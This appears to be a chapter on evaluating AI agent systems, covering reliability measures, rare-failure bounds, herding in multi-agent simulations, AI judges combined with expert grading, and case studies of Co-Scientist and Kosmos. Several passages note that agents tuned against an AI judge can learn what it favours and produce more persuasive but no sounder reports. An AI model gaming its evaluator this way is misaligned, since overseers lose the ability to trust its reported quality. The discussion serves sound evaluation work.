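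Developers call the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds *pass@k*, and the chance that all of them succeed *pass^k*. Which one matters depends on the work. If Lean can check the proofs, one correct proof in five attempts is enough, but an airline's customers need the agent to succeed every time. One programming agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved fewer than 1% all five times (0.344⁵), so it solved some tasks much more reliably than others.

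Setting a model's randomness to zero didn't make its behaviour repeatable, partly because of rounding in the hardware. In one pair of runs at this setting, the model's reasoning was identical until one run continued with "search" and the other with "check". The first searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Early divergence seems to be common. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), 60% of differences in behaviour began in the first two steps. Even when the agents used the same tools in the same order, fewer than 5% of their final texts matched exactly, so an evaluator should compare the texts' conclusions rather than their wording.

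Newer models are still inconsistent. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) had five models attempt 50 professional tasks five times each. Depending on the model, the outcomes of 18% to 46% of tasks varied between pass, partial success and failure across runs. On Terminal-Bench, with a partly newer set of models, 68 of 180 recorded passes did not hold in all five runs, including 21 of the 43 by Claude Fable 5.1.

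Five runs are also too few to measure inconsistency precisely. When Sediqin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 87 tasks, 25% of the results varied, but 46% varied when they repeated the test on 50 of those tasks. In the larger test, the model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time.

For a fixed number of runs, testing new tasks gives a more precise estimate of average success than repeating the same ones, but the council still needs some repeats to estimate reliability. In these experiments, Sonnet's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between repeats of the same task. The average score over T tasks with K repeats each therefore has a variance of about 0.143/T + 0.040/(TK). With 100 runs in total, one run on each of 100 tasks gives a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, while five runs on each of 20 tasks give 8.7.

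*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from success. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. Across 15 models released over 24 months, success rose much faster than overall reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most of these tests used single agents. A group may be less consistent because its members react to one another's variations, or more consistent if a checker corrects them.

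### Failures that haven't happened yet

Suppose none of 100 independent runs produces a report that leaks a confidential document. The true rate of leaks could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate has a 5% chance of getting through 100 runs without one. In general, the upper limit p solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. If the council publishes 500 reports a year, a rate of 3% would mean 15 leaks.

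An evaluator can look for such failures more efficiently by provoking them. Rabanser and colleagues made agents' tools fail 20% of the time, and most of the models coped well. The council could similarly place a confidential file in the team's shared folder and see whether any of it reaches the report. This would show what the team does in that situation, but to estimate how often the team will leak something, the council also needs to know how often such files turn up. The results should list severe failures separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average.

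The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful when agents share a model or a memory. Suppose 100 councils each use the same report team once a day, and each run has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the councils can expect about one bad report a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in ten million. If every failure comes from a shared cause, such as a web page that misleads the model, all 100 runs may fail together on one day in 100. The average is still one bad report a day, but the councils can no longer help one another by comparing reports.

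A shared memory can have the same effect, because a false note written by one agent misleads every agent that reads it. If 100 clean runs came from ten days and all the runs on each day used the same notes, the evaluator may have only ten independent observations. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 26% instead of 3%. Spreading the runs over different days, sources and fresh memories makes a clean record more informative.

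### When the same system ends in different places

Suppose the simulated market settles at €2 for a loaf of bread in half the runs and €4 in the other half. The mean is €3, though no run settles there. With more runs, the evaluator could be surer of the mean, but the mean would be no more useful. Such a system is *path dependent*, which means that early events, including accidental ones, influence where it ends up.

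*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji et al., 2026) adapted an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Agents saw 48 new song titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose without seeing other agents' recommendations. The researchers also ran eight separate "worlds" of 720 agents in which each agent saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and another eight in which the most recommended songs also appeared first.

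When agents chose independently, two random halves of the population recommended almost the same songs. When agents could see how often others had chosen each song, runs with the same model and songs ended with different favourites. The first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' popularity among independent agents did for 12 of the 13 models, and for all 13 when popular songs were listed first. Each run had hundreds of agents, but it produced only one winning song, so an evaluator studying which song wins has only eight observations per condition. Models that scored higher on a general capability index were less influenced by other agents' choices, so newer models may be less influenced too.

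Hashemi and colleagues measure unpredictability as the difference in a song's share of recommendations between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. If a song gets 30% in four worlds and nothing in the other four, its mean share is 15%, which doesn't occur in any world. Of the 28 pairs, 16 differ by 30 points, so the song's score is about 17 points.

For a path-dependent system, the evaluator should show the result of every run, for example as a histogram, and report how often the system reached each outcome. Estimating these frequencies takes more runs than estimating a mean. If one run in ten ends in a price war, there is a 59% chance that none of five runs will end in one, and a 12% chance that none of 20 will.

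Group size can change which outcomes are possible. In the word-choice simulations by Flint and colleagues, early luck could decide the outcome in small groups, but beyond a certain size, every group that settled chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Some large groups never settled. Larger groups aren't always more predictable, though, since the song worlds diverged with 720 agents. One likely reason is that the agents choosing words remembered only their last few games, while the song counts preserved every early lead.

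The evaluator should therefore test several sizes, including the planned one, and add more where the results change abruptly. Averaging across sizes would hide the change.

### Runs from an older version

The system may change while the evaluator is collecting hundreds of runs. In one comparison by Zheng and colleagues, the agents that talked used a DeepSeek model under one provider name, and those that didn't talk used one under a different provider name. The researchers had no record of the exact versions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of a change of model. Evaluators can avoid this problem by running both conditions in random order over the same period and recording the version of every model and tool.

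A new model can also raise or lower reliability. According to Sediqin and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but more on their other benchmark. After an update, earlier runs come from a system that the council no longer uses, so someone has to show that the new one behaves similarly before pooling the results.

Anthropic recommends keeping a set of tasks that an agent already handles almost perfectly and rerunning it to catch declines. If the old report team passed 98% of such questions, an equally reliable new version would fail three or more out of 20 less than 1% of the time. The council should therefore investigate if it sees that many failures before using the new version. Twenty passes would be much weaker evidence that the new version is as reliable, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

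## How can cheap scores and costly assessments be combined?

Rerunning a set of familiar questions after every update is cheap if software can mark the answers, but expensive if a specialist has to spend two days on each report. An AI judge could score every report within minutes, but it makes mistakes that a specialist wouldn't. It makes sense to use both, provided the evaluator knows what they can judge from the cheap scores alone and spends the specialists' time on the rest.

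| Assessment | Cost and speed | Coverage | Validity | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation count | Almost free, immediate | Every report | Low | Low |
| AI judge | Cheap, minutes | Every report | Varies with the kind of work | Weak once agents learn what it likes |
| Specialist | Two days per report | A sample | Higher, though specialists disagree | Better, though persuasive writing can mislead |
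| Actual result, such as tram passengers | Months or years | A few claims | Highest for those claims | High |

### When a cheap score is enough

Sometimes the easiest check to run is also the best one, as when Lean verifies a proof. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that checking a candidate solution takes almost no resources in mathematics and program search, so systems can generate and score huge numbers of them. This approach has improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. Biomedical tests, by contrast, are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer.

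A cheap score is also enough when a mistake would cost less than a specialist's assessment. If choosing the worse of two prompts would waste €200 before anyone noticed, the council shouldn't pay a specialist €1,000 to compare them. It should pay for the comparison if the report will decide whether to build a tram line.

A quick score can serve as a filter that selects which drafts specialists read. Suppose the team produces 200 drafts, 20 of them excellent, and specialists have time to read 40. The 40 highest-scoring drafts might include 15 of the excellent ones, whereas 40 random drafts would include about four. The filter would still discard five excellent drafts, and nobody would find out unless the specialists also read some of the rejected ones.

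### How Google tested Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist, first described in 2025, combines assessments of scientific hypotheses that need few resources with others that need many. A scientist gives it a research goal, and agents built on the Gemini model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, then rework the better ones. The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, and the results become Elo ratings. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026), Gottweis, Weng and colleagues report four kinds of evidence, from these ratings to laboratory experiments.

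The ratings took little enough effort to use on 203 research goals. For each goal, the researchers divided the hypotheses into ten groups by when the system produced them. Both the best rating and the average of the top ten ratings rose from the earliest group to the latest, so more computing produced better hypotheses according to the system's own ratings.

That judgement also guided the work, because the agents used feedback from the tournament to write new hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system does not directly optimise its Elo ratings. Even so, the agents may be learning from this feedback what the ranking agent tends to pick as well as what makes good science. A blind comparison of early and late hypotheses by experts would help to separate the two.

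The researchers checked the ratings against known answers using GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answers were right 78.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the ratings help identify correct answers. But each GPQA question has only four options, one of which is right. The ratings could be less reliable for research goals, which may have many plausible answers that nobody has tested.

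The next test compared Co-Scientist with other models and with people. Seven biomedical experts wrote 15 challenging research goals and gave their best guess at a solution to each. Co-Scientist eventually earned much higher Elo ratings than the experts' guesses and the other models' answers, although newer reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 were competitive and used far less computing. Adding outside competitors makes the ratings more informative, but the comparison still relied on Co-Scientist's own metric. An AI judge may favour its own system's style, or a detailed proposal over a researcher's short guess.

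On 11 of the 15 goals, the experts then rated the output of four AI systems without knowing which system had produced it. Co-Scientist came first, with average scores of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Its average preference rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

Co-Scientist's first-place average rank of 2.36 is only weak evidence that it is better than the other three systems. If the experts had ranked the four systems at random, each would be expected to average 2.5, so over 11 goals Co-Scientist gained only one or two places in total (11 × 0.14 ≈ 1.5). A particular system would average 2.36 or better about 39% of the time by chance. The experts also didn't rate their own best guesses alongside the AI systems' output, so this step can't confirm that Co-Scientist beats people.

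### What the laboratory results can support

The most expensive tests took place in the laboratory, where a drug can fail even if its rationale is convincing. In one application, the system proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts chose five of the 30 highest-ranked proposals for testing, and three of the five drugs killed leukaemia cells. In another, experts chose three of 15 high-ranked proposals for treating liver fibrosis, or scarring, and two of the three reduced it in tests on human liver cells.

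These experiments show that the drugs had measurable effects on cells, which no rating could show, but they don't show how often Co-Scientist's proposals work. Three of the five leukaemia drugs tested succeeded, but the other 25 proposals might all have failed or all have worked, so the success rate for the full list of 30 could be anywhere from 10% (3/30) to 93% (28/30). The experts presumably chose the proposals they thought most promising, which would make the 60% success rate among the five tested drugs an overestimate for the rest.

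Selection also makes it hard to tell which stages of the process are worth paying for, because the system's ranking might have found the good drugs, or the experts might have recognised them in a mediocre list. To find out, the laboratory could also test a few random proposals from the 25 that the experts passed over, and a few from further down the system's ranking. The experts' choice added little if the passed-over proposals work just as often, and the ranking added little if the low-ranked ones do.

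Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports a comparison for the liver results. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, chose two drugs from his own reading and experience. Neither helped, while two of the three drugs Co-Scientist chose did. But if two of the five drugs work and the five are divided at random, both will be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time (3 of the 10 possible pairs). Experts had also narrowed down Co-Scientist's list, so the comparison was partly between one expert and experts with an AI system.

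A drug's success in cells also doesn't show whether it helps patients, which is the most expensive question to answer. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, recommends stating each result with the stronger claim it doesn't support. For a system like Co-Scientist, the evidence can support a candidate drug under the conditions of the search and the experiment, but it does not establish a clinically validated therapy or a general biological mechanism.

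### A discovery that scientists had already made

The third application avoided years of laboratory work by using a question whose answer was known but unpublished. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his colleagues had studied genetic elements that spread between bacteria in virus-like shells, which need a tail to get into a bacterium. After years of experiments, they had found that the elements take tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different species of bacteria.

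Penadés told Levey in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the team deliberately chose a question it had already explored in the laboratory. Within two days, Co-Scientist returned five ranked hypotheses, and the first matched the team's finding. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) add in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that some of the five opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

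This was a clever test because the system couldn't have copied the answer from a publication, and the scientists could check its response immediately. It also tested the ranking, which mattered because a correct hypothesis in fifth place would have been much less useful to someone who could run only one experiment.

Critics have questioned how much of the answer the system had to work out itself. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), it received the research question, the scientists' introduction and their list of references. Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, a repost of a New Scientist article, reports that this material included a 2023 paper by the same team about the elements taking tails from viruses. At the time, the team thought the elements could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell.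 Penadés himself said that "everything was already published, but in different bits".

Combining existing evidence is still useful, and Penadés reported that other AI systems given the problem did not find the answer. But the 2023 paper weakens the claim that Co-Scientist did ten years' work in two days. Much of that work had gone into producing the evidence the system read, and more went into confirming the hypothesis. Google DeepMind suggests that the insight would have saved the team years if Penadés had had it earlier. That may be true, but Co-Scientist might not have been able to produce it in 2015 from the papers available then.

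One success also can't give a success rate. An evaluator could collect, say, 30 unpublished findings from different laboratories, fix the background material for each in advance, and count how often the system puts the right explanation first. Giving the same material to simpler AI systems and to scientists from neighbouring fields would show how hard each question was. Outsiders may find this difficult to arrange. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, told Horizons that the study was "more of a showcase paper" and that scientists would need Google's help to replicate such resource-intensive work.

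### Kosmos and the accuracy of single statements

An evaluator can also save expert time by having experts check only parts of a report. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Kosmos* for a system that explores a dataset for up to 12 hours. Some of its agents analyse the data while others search the literature, and they share findings through a common store. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, too much for anyone to check in full.

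The researchers took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to judge each one "supported" or "refuted". The scientists couldn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to do their own analysis or find their own sources. This kept them from following Kosmos's reasoning and repeating its mistakes.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Counts implied by the percentages |
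|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Accuracy for each type of statement is more useful than overall accuracy. More than two in five synthesis statements, which interpret the data and literature together, were wrong, and these are often the reason people read a report. Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of statement types. If the accuracy of each type stayed the same, a report split equally between data and synthesis statements would be about 72% accurate.

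With only 19 synthesis statements, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 36% to 77%. Even this may be too narrow, because statements from the same report can share a mistake. Mitchener and colleagues also describe the three reports as representative, which doesn't mean they drew them at random. The figures are a good reason to check Kosmos's interpretations first, but they give only a rough idea of how accurate its next report will be.

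The study's estimates of time saved show why it needed accuracy checks. The researchers allowed 15 minutes for each paper Kosmos read and two hours for each data analysis, which came to about 4.1 months of expert work per run. This method would give a run the same credit for reading 1,500 irrelevant papers as for reading 1,500 relevant ones. Seven academic groups that had worked with Kosmos gave a higher estimate, 6.14 months on average. They considered what Kosmos had found, but they relied on memory and judgement because nobody had done the same work by hand for comparison.

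### Correcting many cheap scores with a few expert grades

Suppose an AI judge has scored 1,000 of the report team's reports and passed 70% of them. Specialists and the judge have both graded another 100, chosen at random from the same stream. One way to combine these grades is *prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adds the judge's average score to an estimate of its average error.

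Let Y be a specialist's grade for a report, with 1 for sound and 0 for unsound, and let f be the judge's score on the same scale. Writing E for the average over all reports,

E(Y) = E(f) + E(Y − f).

The average specialist grade, E(Y), equals E(f) + E(Y − f), where f is the judge's score. This is true however bad the judge is, because the two f terms cancel. The judge's 1,000 scores give a precise estimate of E(f), 0.70 in this example. The 100 reports with both scores give an estimate of E(Y − f). If the specialists' grades on those reports average 0.10 lower than the judge's scores, the estimated share of sound reports is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60.

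The earlier method of correcting a pass rate required separate error rates for good and bad reports. This one needs only the average difference, and its uncertainty is easy to calculate. The two groups of reports are independent, so their variances add:

variance = σ²(f)/N + σ²(Y − f)/n,

where N is 1,000 and n is 100. The judge's scores have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the first term is only 0.00021. Almost everything depends on how much the correction varies from one report to another.

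The judge from the earlier example accepted 90% of good reports and rejected 60% of bad ones. It disagrees with the specialists on 22% of reports, being too lenient on 16% and too strict on 6%. The corrections have a mean of −0.16 + 0.06 = −0.10 and a variance of 0.22 − 0.10² = 0.21. The standard error of the estimate is √(0.00021 + 0.0021) ≈ 0.048. Using the specialists' 100 grades alone would give √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, so adding the judge's 1,000 scores barely reduces the error.

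If the judge disagrees on only 10% of reports and is too lenient each time, the average correction is still −0.10, but the variance of the corrections falls to 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.09, and the standard error falls to √(0.00021 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.033.

| Method | Disagreement with specialists | Standard error | Specialists' grades needed alone for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | – | 0.049 | 100 |
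| Judge with errors in both directions | 22% | 0.048 | 104 |
| Judge that is only ever too lenient | 10% | 0.033 | 216 |
| Judge whose verdicts are unrelated to quality | 46% | 0.069 | 51 |

Using the lenient judge saves grading 116 reports, or 232 days of work at two days each. Using an unrelated judge makes the estimate worse than ignoring it, because the correction adds more noise than its scores remove. A biased judge can still be useful if its errors are predictable, because the method removes its average bias.

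An evaluator can get a more precise estimate from a mediocre judge by giving its scores less weight. The estimate is then the specialists' average plus λ times the difference between the judge's average on the 1,000 reports and its average on the 100. Setting λ to 1 gives the method above, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores. For the judge that disagrees on 22% of reports, the best weight is about 0.5, which lowers the standard error from 0.048 to 0.042.

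More scores from the lenient judge can't make up for too few specialists' grades. Even if the judge scored a million reports, the standard error would fall only from 0.033 to 0.030, because the uncertainty in the correction would remain. Like the earlier correction, the method estimates an average without identifying the unsound reports, and it assumes the specialists' grades are correct.

### Spending the specialists' time

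The calculation works only if the specialists grade a random sample. If they graded the 100 most suspicious-looking reports, the average correction would reflect only those reports and make the team seem worse than it is. But a random sample is an inefficient way to find mistakes. In the Kosmos study, checking all 19 synthesis statements turned up eight errors, whereas 19 statements drawn at random from the 102 would have contained about four.

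The council therefore needs to divide its budget between estimating quality and looking for failures. Specialists looking for failures could start with the highest-scoring reports and those on which two AI judges disagree. They should also read reports that will influence expensive decisions. A failure found this way is a reason to fix the team, but the council can't just add it to the random sample and recalculate the average.

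Evaluators can combine scores with specialists' assessments if they record how they chose each report to assess. Suppose an alarm flags 50 of 1,000 reports, and specialists read all 50 and a random 50 of the other 950. They find 20 unsound reports in the first group and 5 in the second, or 25% of the reports they read. But each report in the second group represents 19 unflagged reports, so the estimate for all 1,000 is (20 + 5 × 19) / 1,000 = 11.5%. An estimated 95 of these 115 unsound reports raised no alarm, so specialists who read only the flagged reports would have missed most of them.

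The council should split the time for checks according to what it still has to decide. Before choosing between two versions of the team, it should spend most of the time on random samples from both. Once it has chosen, it probably knows the average well enough that more random checks would mostly confirm it. It should then spend more of the time searching for rare, serious failures, while still checking a small random sample each month in case the judge's errors change.

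The judge's error rates will probably change if developers use its scores to improve the team. As in the earlier example, the reports can become more persuasive, which raises the pass rate even though no more of them are sound. Specialists therefore have to grade a fresh sample after the tuning so that the evaluator can calculate a new correction.

Expert grades can also become less useful for testing a judge when they are reused. If developers adjust the judge's prompt until it agrees with the same 100 grades, some of that agreement will come from quirks of those reports, and the judge will look more accurate than it is. They could use 60 of the grades to adjust the prompt and keep 40 for a final test, which would give a less precise but less biased estimate. If they then use the test results to make further changes, the 40 grades will also need replacing after several rounds.

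Checks on new cases become more important as agents take over more of the testing. Torres (2026), in *No. 023*, describes a newer version of Co-Scientist, from August 2026, that runs whole research cycles and can operate laboratory equipment. In one project, it found a way of organising a model's computation that outperformed six leading models on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. A system like this can score many designs in the time a specialist takes to assess one. Specialists' limited time is therefore best spent assessing the winning design on cases the search did not use.
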